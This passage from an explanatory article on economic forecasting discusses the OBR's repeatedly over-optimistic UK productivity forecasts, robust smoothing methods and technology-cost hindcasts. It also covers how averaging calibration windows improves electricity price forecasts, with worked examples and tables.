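This does not mean that a currency forecaster should switch to these models, because the test they used can give a significant result even when the no-change forecast had smaller errors in the sample. The test addresses the first of Clark and McCracken's two questions, whether the extra variables have any predictive value when their coefficients are known. The correction also covers only the search over windows, so a researcher who tries many countries and models can still find some successes by chance.

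## British productivity after 2008: forecasts that kept returning to the old trend

Most of the tests so far used forecasts that researchers reconstructed afterwards, but British productivity has a record of actual forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent official forecaster since 2010, forecasts output per hour worked up to five years ahead, usually twice a year. Each forecast has its own origin and uses only the data available at the time. The OBR also relies on judgement, so its forecasts are not pure extrapolations, but its assumption about long-run growth draws heavily on past averages.

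The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) puts average growth in output per hour at 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024. If a forecaster in 2010 had extended the pre-crisis rate for five years and productivity had then grown by 0.6% a year, the forecast would have been 7.7% too high. A no-change forecast would have been only 3% too low.

### Forecasts and outcomes

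The OBR usually forecast a gradual return to a medium-term rate, which it lowered over time:

| Origin | Medium-term forecast of trend growth in output per hour | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | about 2.2% a year | 0.4% a year, 2020–2024 |
| March 2017 | 1.8% by 2021 | 0.4% a year, 2020–2024 |
| November 2017 | about 1.25% | 0.4% a year, 2020–2024 |
| March 2025 | 1.3% by 2029 | not yet known |
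| November 2025 | 1.0% by 2030 | not yet known |
| March 2026 | 1.0% by 2030 | not yet known |

The first figure comes from *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), in which the OBR acknowledges that successive forecasts were too optimistic. The second comes from a 2017 news report in the News Sniffer archive. The OBR puts its November 2017 cut at 0.5 percentage points, and the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* puts it at 0.6, so the new rate was 1.3% or 1.2%. The comparison with later growth is rough because the forecasts are for underlying growth at the end of the period, while the outcomes are averages that include the pandemic. Even so, the first forecast was about 1.8 points a year too high, and the one made after the large cut was still more than 0.8 points too high.

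At short horizons, the OBR's forecasts stayed closer to recent data. In March 2025 it forecast growth of 0.2% for that year and 1.1% for 2026, according to the LSE's *How to cure the UK's low productivity* (2025). The assumed recovery therefore had little effect on the first year of the forecast but a large effect on the fifth.

The OBR also publishes a yearly evaluation of its own forecasts. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines three forecasts of total output (real GDP) that all end in the financial year 2024–25:

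| Origin | Horizon | Forecast cumulative growth | Actual | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1 year | 1.2% | 1.5% | +0.3 |
| March 2023 | 2 years | 2.3% | 1.6% | −0.8 |
| July 2020 | 5 years | 20.5% | 18.1% | −2.4 |

(The two-year error reflects rounding. The July 2020 figures come from a scenario, not an official forecast, and growth was high because it started from the pandemic slump.)

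These errors are an imperfect guide to productivity. GDP equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and immigration raised the labour supply by more than the OBR had expected. Extra hours can therefore offset part of the effect on GDP of a shortfall in output per hour.

The evaluation attributes a large part of the differences to unexpected shocks. This is a fair defence of the July 2020 scenario, whose forecasters could not have foreseen the energy crisis of 2022, but a much weaker one of the productivity forecasts, which were repeatedly too high from origins long after the financial crisis. In the terms of the worked example, the OBR could not have avoided the first errors after the break, but it was also slow to recover from it.

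### Why the OBR expected a recovery

In an early forecast, the OBR called the return of sustained productivity growth its "key judgement", as City AM's *Productivity puzzle troubles UK forecasters* reported. Robert Chote, then its chairman, explained in 2017 that the OBR had judged that whatever was holding productivity back after the crisis would fade.

Long-run averages supported forecasts of a return to the old trend. The OBR's *Productivity growth long term* describes a fifty-year projection in which productivity grows by 1.8% a year, a rate between the nineteenth- and twentieth-century averages. A training window of two centuries gives very little weight to the years since 2008.

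The OBR first lowered its productivity forecast in 2016. According to the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, the OBR accepted that March that at least some of the weakness was probably lasting. It lowered the forecast again in November because of the expected effects of Brexit, and made a larger cut a year later.

The OBR later assumed that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, would return to halfway between its pre-crisis and post-crisis averages. For output per hour, with averages of 2.1% before the crisis and 0.6% after it, the same rule would give 1.35%. If the new rate lasts, the rule removes only half of the bias, as does averaging the forecasts from an old and a recent window.

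City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves* reported that the OBR kept its medium-term productivity growth forecast unchanged in March 2025, citing volatile data and temporary factors. The OBR cut the forecast from 1.3% to 1.0% that November. By then, it thought a rapid rebound from the pandemic and the energy crisis was less likely. It also gave structural reasons for continued weakness, including less trade relative to output, smaller contributions from finance and manufacturing, and more employment in health and social care, where productivity is lower.

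The new forecast still assumed a partial recovery. It had trend growth rising from 0.3% in 2024 to 0.7% in 2025 and 1.0% in 2030, partly because the OBR expected the effects of past shocks to fade and artificial intelligence to add about 0.2 percentage points by the end of the forecast. Its alternative scenarios had medium-term growth of 1.5% and 0.5%. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (March 2026) kept the central figure at 1.0%.

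### Why a model can repeat its error

In the 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic models sometimes forecast badly for years in a row. They concluded that the main cause is a shift in the long-run average that a model's forecasts return to. Other faults, such as a missing variable, usually do less damage as long as the averages stay the same.

A first-order autoregression of yearly growth shows how this happens:

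next growth = long-run average + b × (latest growth − long-run average)

Suppose the model's long-run average is still 2.1% and b is 0.5, but growth has settled at 0.6%. The forecast for next year is 2.1 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 2.1) = 1.35%. Each further step closes half of the remaining gap to 2.1%, so the forecasts for years two to five are 1.73%, 1.91%, 2.01% and 2.05%. The error is 0.75 percentage points in the first year and approaches 1.5, the full fall in average growth. After five years, the forecast level of productivity is about 6% too high.

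A year later, growth has again been 0.6%, and the model produces the same five forecasts. Refitting it on an expanding window lowers the average only slowly. For example, ten years at 2.1% followed by five at 0.6% still average 1.6%.

Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, use an equation of this kind as a small-scale version of the OBR's forecasting model, which the Treasury built in the 1970s. In the full model, one shift can alter many equations at once, and it can take many periods to find out which parameters have changed.

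Their explanation probably attributes too much of the error to the model. Chote described the expected recovery as a judgement, and the OBR still calls its medium-term rate an assumption. Forecasters who believed the slowdown was temporary would have made the same errors even with a fully up-to-date model.

### Repairing the forecasts, and the cost in noise

One repair is to add the model's latest error to its next forecasts. In the example, the model forecast 1.35% for the latest year and growth was 0.6%, so the error was −0.75 percentage points. Adding this error to the equation at every step gives a forecast of 0.6% at all horizons, which is exactly right.

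Adding back the latest error can go badly wrong when growth is noisy. Suppose that growth in the last three years was 0.4%, 0.2% and 1.2%, so the average is still 0.6%, and that growth in the next five years will be 0.6% a year. The model's forecast for the latest year was 2.1 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 2.1) = 1.15%. Because growth was unusually good that year, at 1.2%, the error is only +0.05, and after adding it back the forecast still rises towards the old average of 2.1%.

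A second repair removes the long-run average from the equation. Subtracting last year's equation from this year's gives:

next change in growth = b × latest change in growth

Growth has just risen by 1 point, so the model forecasts a further rise of 0.5 points, to 1.7%. This matches the previous forecast, which adds the error of 0.05 points to the original model's 1.65%. With the same b, the two repairs give the same forecasts at every horizon. A simpler version assumes no further change, so it forecasts that growth will stay at its latest rate.

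Averaging over the last two years makes both repairs less sensitive to one odd year. The model's last two errors were −1.05 and +0.05, which average −0.5, and the last two growth rates average 0.7%.

| Method | Growth forecast, year 1 | Growth forecast, year 5 | Level too high after 5 years, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.65% | 2.07% | 6.6 |
| Add latest error, or use differences | 1.70% | 2.17% | 7.0 |
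| Add average of last two errors | 1.15% | 1.10% | 2.6 |
| Continue latest growth | 1.20% | 1.20% | 3.0 |
| Continue average of last two growth rates | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.5 |

Smoothing does well here partly because the good year followed a bad one. More generally, relying on only one or two years of growth adds noise to the forecast. If growth varies independently from year to year around its average, with a standard deviation of σ, a forecaster who knew the true average would have an RMSE of σ for next year's growth. Continuing the latest growth rate raises this to 1.41σ, because the forecast and the outcome contain noise from different years. Averaging the last two years gives 1.22σ.

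If the true average has fallen by d, a forecast that still uses the old average has a mean square error of σ² + d². Continuing the latest rate is more accurate only if d is larger than σ, and using the two-year average is more accurate only if d is larger than 0.71σ. British productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points, so the two-year average would have been more accurate than the old average unless σ, the standard deviation of the yearly noise, was above 2.1 points. This calculation applies once both years come from the new period. One year after the shift, the two-year average still includes a year of old growth, so it has adjusted only halfway.

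### Smooth robust forecasts and the official ones

In 2022 Martinez, Castle and Hendry published a smoothed method of this kind, the Smooth Random Walk. Castle, Hendry and Martinez explain in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (2026) that it averages over the previous two years while allowing for the dynamics of the system. It builds on earlier work in which Hendry rewrote the forecasts of standard economic models so that they adjust quickly after a shift. A forecaster can apply the method without repairing the whole model.

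The comparison covers smoothed forecasts of British productivity and the OBR's forecasts, from one quarter to five years ahead. From 2010 to early 2020, the smoothed forecasts had a substantially lower RMSE at horizons beyond about five quarters. When the comparison is extended to the third quarter of 2025, the two are about equally accurate up to about ten quarters ahead. Beyond that, the smoothed forecasts are more accurate, by a margin that grows with the horizon.

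The OBR changed its measure of productivity in November 2022, and Castle and colleagues followed the definition it used at each origin. They also used the figures for output and hours worked that were available at the time, whereas the 2022 paper used the latest figures for hours throughout. They measured forecast errors against the latest figures.

The years after 2020 are the more valuable part of the test because most of those data arrived after the researchers had designed the method. The pandemic may explain the smaller advantage at medium horizons, since productivity swung sharply and a two-year average would have carried those swings into later forecasts.

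The evidence for the longest horizon is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because only two five-year forecasts fit between early 2010 and early 2020 without overlapping, and both cover the same slowdown. A separate comparison on the new measure starts in 2022, so it cannot yet include a completed five-year forecast. The smoothed method's benchmark was also weak, since almost any method that adjusted quickly to the lower growth rate would have beaten forecasts of a return to the old one.

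Recent data show how a short window could fail. In official figures based on the Labour Force Survey, a household survey with sampling problems, output per hour fell by 0.5% a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025. A plain two-year average would have predicted a continuing decline. Measures that use other employment data show that productivity grew over the same period, though no faster than in the 2010s. The OBR avoided this mistake by relying on longer averages.

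### A pause or a break

The change in trend is easy to see in hindsight. *Why productivity growth is important* (2025), a post on the blog Soft Machines, fitted two straight trends to the data and dated the break between them to 2005, before the financial crisis. Growth was 2.1% a year before the break and 0.48% after it. But a forecaster in 2010 had only a few years of weak data, most of them during a deep recession.

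According to the economics blog longandvariable, in *The budget, the OBR, and futurology*, it was reasonable at that point to hope that productivity would return fully to its old path. To make up the lost ground, it would have had to grow faster than before the crisis for a while. By that standard, a forecast that productivity would return only to its old growth rate was somewhat pessimistic.

Ceasing to forecast a recovery too early could also have led to a large error. If growth had returned to 2.1% at once, a forecast of 0.6% a year would have put productivity 7.1% too low after five years, almost as large an error as from forecasting 2.1% when growth was 0.6%.

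Data revisions were another reason to wait. Earlier figures had shown growth after the pandemic rising towards the OBR's assumption. The think tank IPPR argued in *Navigating in the fog* that the latest figures in 2025 did not justify an immediate downgrade. Non-provisional data matched the OBR's March forecast, and statisticians typically revise productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points within three years, which is as large as the average growth rate of the 2010s.

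How long patience remained reasonable depends on how long such pauses usually last. Suppose that in 2008 a forecaster gave an 80% chance to a pause and 20% to a permanent break, and that a pause has the same chance of ending in each year. Every further year of weak growth makes the pause less likely:

| Years of weak growth | Probability of a pause, if 25% of pauses end each year | If 10% end each year |
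|---|---|---|
| 0 (2008) | 80% | 80% |
| 5 (2013) | 49% | 70% |
| 9 (2017) | 23% | 61% |
| 17 (2025) | 3% | 40% |

Under the first assumption, the OBR should have lowered its forecast substantially several years before 2016. Under the second, it could still have thought in 2017 that a pause was more likely than a break. Past British data contain too few long slowdowns to show which assumption is better. But under both, the OBR should have lowered its forecast a little every year, because each year without a recovery is evidence against a pause. Instead, it made its largest cut nine years after the crisis.

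## Technology costs: how forecast error grows with the horizon

British productivity data include only one long slowdown. Records of technology costs cover dozens of products, so researchers can pool the forecast errors from rolling-origin tests, which they call hindcasts, and check whether the errors grow with the horizon as theory predicts.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to test six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar power to aluminium and beer. The researchers fitted the formulas to series 10 to 39 years long, using an expanding window. Two of the formulas were Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, under which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law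 was close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

Each error is the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost. The square root of this error started high and then grew by roughly 0.025 per year of horizon. It started high partly because each forecast begins from the fitted line, which can be far from the latest cost.

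Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead started each forecast from the latest cost and continued the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years. This is the rule from the ten-point example, applied to logarithms. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years. They chose the short window because it allowed more forecasts, and did not expect it to be the most accurate.

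### Shocks that stay for good

This method suits a series that follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random, with a standard deviation of σ. Each year starts from the previous year's actual cost, so the effect of a shock is permanent. If a shortage raises this year's cost by 5%, the expected cost in every later year is also 5% higher.

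A forecast h years ahead adds h times the estimated drift to the latest log cost, and its error has two parts. The first is the sum of the h shocks still to come. If they are independent, their variances add up to hσ². The second part comes from the estimated drift. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by h multiplies its variance by h². The two parts involve shocks from different years, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add:

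error variance = σ²(h + h²/m)

The table compares this with the error of a least-squares line in the earlier worked example, where each disturbance lasts only one period. Five yearly changes require six data points, and twenty require 21.

| Error variance, in multiples of σ² | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, m = 5 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| Random walk, m = 20 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
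| Fixed line plus noise, 6 points | 1.9 | 4.4 | 30 |
| Fixed line plus noise, 21 points | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

For the random walk, future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the horizon is as long as the window. Most of the error comes from the estimated drift at longer horizons and from future shocks at shorter ones, where more past data therefore helps little. Solar modules have a σ of about 0.15. With m = 5, one standard deviation of error at twenty years is 1.5 in logarithms, which corresponds to a cost of 4.5 times the forecast or 1/4.5 of it. The factor falls to 2.6 with m = 20, and would be 2.0 if the drift were known exactly.

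If a series scatters around a fixed line and the forecaster knows that line exactly, the forecast error has variance σ² at every horizon. A forecaster who assumes a fixed line when shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, will therefore give ranges that are much too narrow at long horizons. Most of the technology series were too short for standard tests to distinguish between the two models. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

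### How well the formula predicted the errors

Some technologies are much more volatile than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the volatility of the five yearly changes used to make that forecast. The mean squares of these scaled errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate but were roughly twice as large as predicted.

Correlated shocks could explain the gap. If a year of unexpectedly high costs tends to be followed by another, the shocks cancel out less. Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon up to 20 years. With m = 5 and the same volatility of yearly changes, this correlation raises the theoretical variance of the forecast error at 20 years from 100 to 171 times σ², but hardly changes it at one year.

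They chose 0.63 to match these same errors, so the agreement on their overall size is not independent evidence for the model. It is more impressive that one value for all technologies worked at so many horizons. However, direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, too low to reproduce the distribution of the errors. The higher value may therefore also be making up for something else the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to be higher than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

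When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the training window, m, from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as expected if the drift were constant. They found no sign that older data made the forecasts worse. By contrast, a long base period made straight-line forecasts of Florida's population much worse.

Two problems weaken the evidence for long windows. Only the longer series had 16 yearly changes, so the comparison mixes the effect of window length with that of the choice of technologies. Dividing errors by estimated volatility also favours long windows, because an estimate from four yearly changes is often much too low and inflates the scaled error. For uncorrelated shocks, this alone triples the average squared scaled error at m = 4 but raises it by only 15% at m = 16. Some of the reported improvement therefore comes from better volatility estimates rather than better cost forecasts.

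### Forecasts that use production

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test of Wright's law on 51 technologies, again with m = 5 and horizons of up to 20 years. The test used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not have, yet Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law.

Cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so the two laws give nearly the same forecast until that rate changes. For solar modules, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years and the price fell by 23% per doubling, or about 11% a year.

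In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the Wright's law method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They supplied the method with the later production figures. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges, though many of the forecasts overlap. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were wide because the record was short and volatile.

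Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections from the large energy-economy models that inform climate policy. On average, the projected cost of solar systems fell by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and no projection had it falling by as much as 6%. The actual cost fell by 15% a year. Many such models set floors on costs, and actual solar costs repeatedly fell below them.

Sometimes a cost decline slows for reasons a forecaster can see in advance. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen at all. If turbines and other costs each start as half of the total, the total falls by 2% in the first year but by only about 1% a year after 25 years, because turbines are then a smaller share. Extrapolating the total would miss this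 slowdown, which happens without a trend break in either part.

### Solar modules: a halt that ended

In the mid-2000s, solar module prices stopped falling and rose for a time, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, reported that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived.

A short window would have given poor forecasts here. Suppose a price falls by 10% a year for fifteen years and then stays flat for five. With m = 5, the estimated drift is zero, so the forecast is no further change. If the price then falls by 15% a year, as solar costs did in the 2010s, the ten-year forecast is five times the actual price. With m = 20, it is 2.3 times the actual price.

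The halt was temporary. Prices then fell faster than before, which brought them at least part of the way back to the old trend. A random walk has no tendency to return to an earlier trend, so the fixed line had an advantage here. The solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues started from their fitted line, well below the latest price, and so assumed an immediate return to the old trend.

Starting from the 2013 cost of $0.82 per watt, Farmer and Lafond forecast that module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their central forecast for 2023 works out at about $0.30 in 2013 dollars, or roughly $0.33 in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, well inside the forecast range.

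For 2026, the same forecast gives about $0.30 in current dollars. In September, modules cost $0.11 per watt in China, $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States, according to Fazal (2026), in *Solar Panel Prices 2026*. The American price includes the effect of new tariffs. Casey (2026), in *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*, reported that the median import price rose by more than 40%. There was no comparable rise elsewhere. SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) reported that Chinese export prices had recovered from their August lows but were still below their early-July level at the end of September.

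### Battery packs: the rises of 2022 and 2026

The research firm BloombergNEF has tracked the average price of lithium-ion battery packs since 2010. The price rose for the first time in 2022 but fell in each of the next three years, so the rise did not start a lasting upward trend. These declines do not show whether prices fully returned to their old path or stayed somewhat above it.

The second rise came in 2026. The average price rose 5%, from $111 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, but was still 92% below its 2010 level after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). These figures imply an average fall of 16% a year from 2010 to 2025. Another such fall would have brought the price to about $94, so the actual price was a quarter above the trend.

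Under a random walk, that whole difference carries forward. Extending the average change since 2010 from the 2025 price gives a 2030 forecast of $47. Repeating this a year later, from the 2026 price, gives $62. Most of the increase comes from the higher starting price, and the rest from a slightly slower estimated decline.

It is too early to classify the 2026 rise. Prices for stationary storage packs rose by 23% as demand surged, while those for electric-vehicle packs rose by only 2%. Prices rose by 16% in North America and fell by 4% in Europe. BloombergNEF expects the average to fall again in 2027, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

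Only some causes of the price rise seem likely to reverse. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) quotes an industry executive who said that lithium carbonate, a key raw material, had fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000. That should reverse part of the increase. But China introduced a 2% consumption tax on batteries in September 2026 and will double it a year later. It will also end its export tax rebate in January 2027. These tax changes would probably shift the level of prices without changing their trend.

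### Technologies missing from the tests

The main objection to these hindcasts is that the data favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, which excludes products that manufacturers soon abandoned. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published studies of falling costs and warned of strong sample bias. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list biased data selection among the common faults of energy technology forecasts.

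Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas pipelines. They judged this on each technology's full record, including the years they later used to score the forecasts, which a real forecaster could not have seen. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then became more expensive could therefore have been dropped, although it would have produced some of the largest errors.

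Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies. This shows that the findings don't depend on a small group of technologies, but repeating the analysis cannot correct the selection bias, because every technology in both halves had already passed the test.

The omission could matter a great deal, since Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The error formula does not require falling costs, since a random walk can have zero drift. The bias is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that past declines continue than for the claim that errors grow predictably with the horizon. A fairer test would select technologies at each origin using only the data available then, and keep scoring their forecasts even if their costs later stop falling.

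## Day-ahead electricity prices: averaging short and long windows

In the technology tests, only the longest series had enough data for long windows, which made the effect of window length hard to isolate. Electricity markets set new prices every day, which gives researchers enough data to fit one model to windows of many lengths and compare the forecasts on the same market and days.

In most European markets, buyers and sellers submit bids each morning for every hour of the next day. Around noon, an auction sets each hour's price where supply meets demand, as Marcjasz explains in *Deep learning in point, probabilistic and ensemble forecasting of electricity prices* (2023). Bidders therefore need 24 price forecasts before the auction closes. Prices jump when demand is high and there is little wind or sun. They can fall below zero when renewable output is high, because coal plant operators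 may lose less by paying buyers to take their power than by stopping and restarting their plants.

Each day is a new forecast origin. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) describes a test with a two-year window and 2,559 origins. Each forecast covers only the next day, so forecasts from consecutive origins do not overlap. The 24 hourly errors within a day are strongly correlated, so *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) averages each day's errors before testing whether one method is significantly better than another. The short horizon also limits what these tests can show about trend forecasts, because an error in the slope has no time to grow.

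### One model, many windows

The usual model is a separate regression for each hour of the day. It predicts tomorrow's price at 6 p.m., for example, from the 6 p.m. prices one, two and seven days earlier, the previous day's lowest, highest and last prices, and the day of the week. Most versions also include forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, so they do more than extrapolate past prices. Forecasters refit the model every day on a window of fixed length, which they call the calibration window.

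Researchers used to choose the window's length with little justification. *Recent advances in electricity price forecasting* (Weron, 2022) reports lengths from 10 days to six years. *A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows* (Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron, 2018) instead averages the forecasts from windows of 28 to 728 days, much as economists do for series with breaks. The average was more accurate than the forecasts from any one "optimal" window, and an average over a few carefully selected windows was more accurate still.

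*Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2018) extended the comparison to three markets: Nord Pool in northern Europe, PJM in the northeastern United States, and the joint German and Austrian market. The table gives the mean absolute errors of the larger of the paper's two model types, in each market's currency per megawatt-hour. The six windows are 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days long.

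| Market and data | 28 days | 56 days | 364 days | 728 days | 1,092 days | Average, all windows of 56–728 days | Average, six windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool, raw | 3.42 | 2.42 | 2.19 | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| Nord Pool, transformed | 3.35 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| PJM, raw | 5.14 | 3.69 | 3.38 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 3.40 | 3.44 |
| PJM, transformed | infinite | 3.37 | 3.09 | 3.12 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.99 |
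| Germany–Austria, raw | 7.59 | 5.39 | 4.77 | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.73 |
| Germany–Austria, transformed | 7.56 | 5.13 | 4.62 | 4.65 | 4.74 | 4.59 | 4.59 |

The six-window average was more accurate than the two-year window in every row, by 1% to 14%. It also beat the best of the five single windows in four of the six rows. In the other two, the raw data for Nord Pool and PJM, it was about 2% worse than the best window. But the best window was three years in one market and one year in the other, which a forecaster could hardly have known in advance.

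Weighting the windows by their past accuracy usually helped a little more. On the raw PJM data, it reduced the six-window error from 3.44 to 3.32.

The transformation replaces each price with its inverse hyperbolic sine:

asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

For large prices, this transformation behaves like a logarithm, so spikes have less influence on the fitted model, but unlike a logarithm it works for negative prices. On the raw PJM data, the three-year window had a 28% larger error than the one-year window. After the transformation, its error was only 2% larger. Marcjasz and colleagues suggest that long windows did badly in PJM because they included spikes from an earlier, more volatile period, and this result supports their explanation.

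But the transformation makes very short windows risky. The forecaster has to reverse it to get a price, and the reverse function grows exponentially. If the transformed forecast of a high price is too high by 3, the price forecast is about 20 times too high. Errors this large can occur with a month of data, which is barely enough to fit the model. In PJM, the errors were so large that the table lists them as infinite. Marcjasz and colleagues therefore recommended 56 days as the shortest window, instead of the 28 days in the earlier study.

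### Why six windows can match 673

A forecaster who uses all 673 possible window lengths from 56 to 728 days must fit 16,152 regressions a day, compared with 144 for six windows.

Most of the extra regressions add almost no information. A 727-day window and a 728-day window share all but one day of data, so their forecasts have nearly the same errors, and averaging them changes little. A 56-day window contains only 8% of the data in a 728-day window, so their errors differ more and partly cancel. If two forecasts have RMSEs of a and b, and the correlation between their errors is r, the mean square error of their average is:

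(a² + b² + 2rab) / 4

Suppose the long window has an RMSE of 10 and the short window an RMSE of 11. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average of the two forecasts has an RMSE of 9.7, which is lower than either. If the correlation is 0.99, the average has an RMSE of 10.5, and the forecaster would do better to use the long window alone.

The six-window average also gives more weight to recent data, because windows of up to 112 days make up half of the six but only 8% of the 673. It therefore adapts faster when prices start to behave differently. Its three long windows keep it fairly steady when price behaviour doesn't change, so the forecaster does not have to know in advance whether it will change tomorrow.

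### Selecting similar periods

An average over windows still includes old data from periods that no longer resemble the present. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, tried to remove those periods. Their method searches the last two years for up to 12 change points, which are dates on which the level or variability of prices changed. It keeps an earlier period in the training data only if that period's median price lies within the range of the middle 95% of prices since the latest change point.

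The selected data can therefore skip a misleading period in the middle, which no single window can do.

The researchers tested the method on German prices, using the last 736 days of a record that ended in 2020:

| Method | RMSE, raw or standardized prices | RMSE, transformed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year window | 8.29 | 7.73 |
| Two-year window, similar periods only | – | 7.60 |
| Average of six windows | 8.03 | 7.10 |
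| Average of three short windows and the similar periods | – | 7.08 |

Selecting similar periods reduced the error of the two-year window by 1.7%. Averaging six windows reduced it by 8.2%, and adding selection to the average reduced the error by only another 0.2%. Neither gain from selection was statistically significant, and fitting the selected data took six times as long as fitting the plain two-year window. Selection was slightly more accurate than the best single window (233 days), but the researchers could identify that window only after the test.

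### The price crisis of 2021 and 2022

The test period ended just before European prices changed far more. *A Comparative Study of Factor Models for Different Periods* (2023) dates the break in Austrian prices to around the second quarter of 2021. German prices peaked around August 2022 and then gradually returned to their usual range, as El Mahtout and Ziel describe in *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026). The crisis was therefore a long but mostly temporary disturbance.

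Gas was the main cause. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for every seller, and that plant often burns gas. *Deep Learning for Cross-Border Electricity Price Forecasting* (Elashhab, Papineni and colleagues, 2026) approximates the resulting price by dividing the gas price by a plant efficiency of 55% and adding 0.4 times the carbon price. By this formula, with carbon at €80 a tonne, a rise in the gas price from €30 to €200 per megawatt-hour raises the electricity price from €87 to €396.

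A simplified example shows how window length matters in such a crisis. Suppose the price is €50 for years, rises to €250 for 180 days and then falls back to €50. Each forecast is the average price in its window:

| Date | Actual price | 56-day window | 728-day window | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days after the rise | €250 | €150 | €58 | €104 |
| 56 days after the rise | €250 | €250 | €65 | €158 |
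| First day after the fall | €50 | €250 | €99 | €175 |
| 28 days after the fall | €50 | €150 | €99 | €125 |
| 56 days after the fall | €50 | €50 | €99 | €75 |
| One year after the fall | €50 | €50 | €99 | €75 |

When the price rises, the short window adapts within eight weeks, while the long one barely moves. When the price falls, the short window contains only crisis data, and its forecast is €200 too high. The long window is more accurate for the first six weeks, but it keeps some crisis data for two years. Both forecasts are too low when the price rises and too high when it falls, so averaging them cannot cancel the errors and only avoids the worst ones.

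Real models follow the price level much faster than this because they include the previous day's price. But their other coefficients, such as how much the price rises with demand, can still be out of date.

Sgarlato (2023), in *Statistical electricity price forecasting*, observed this during the fall in prices. Sgarlato refitted several models for Germany every day from October 2022 to April 2023. One model estimated a curve relating the price to the demand that wind, solar power and imports do not cover. It combined four versions of the curve, fitted to the last one, two, four and eight weeks, with weights based on their past accuracy.

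On 1 October, the eight-week data still included the extreme gas prices of August, and the eight-week curve differed greatly from the others. The one-week curve had the largest weight. Even eight weeks can therefore be too long just after a peak. By the end of April, when gas prices were steadier, the curves based on longer windows had gained weight. Weights based on past accuracy are also slow to adjust, and Sgarlato found that they sometimes produced a poor combination because a model that had recently done well could do badly once conditions changed.

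### Forecast errors during and after the crisis

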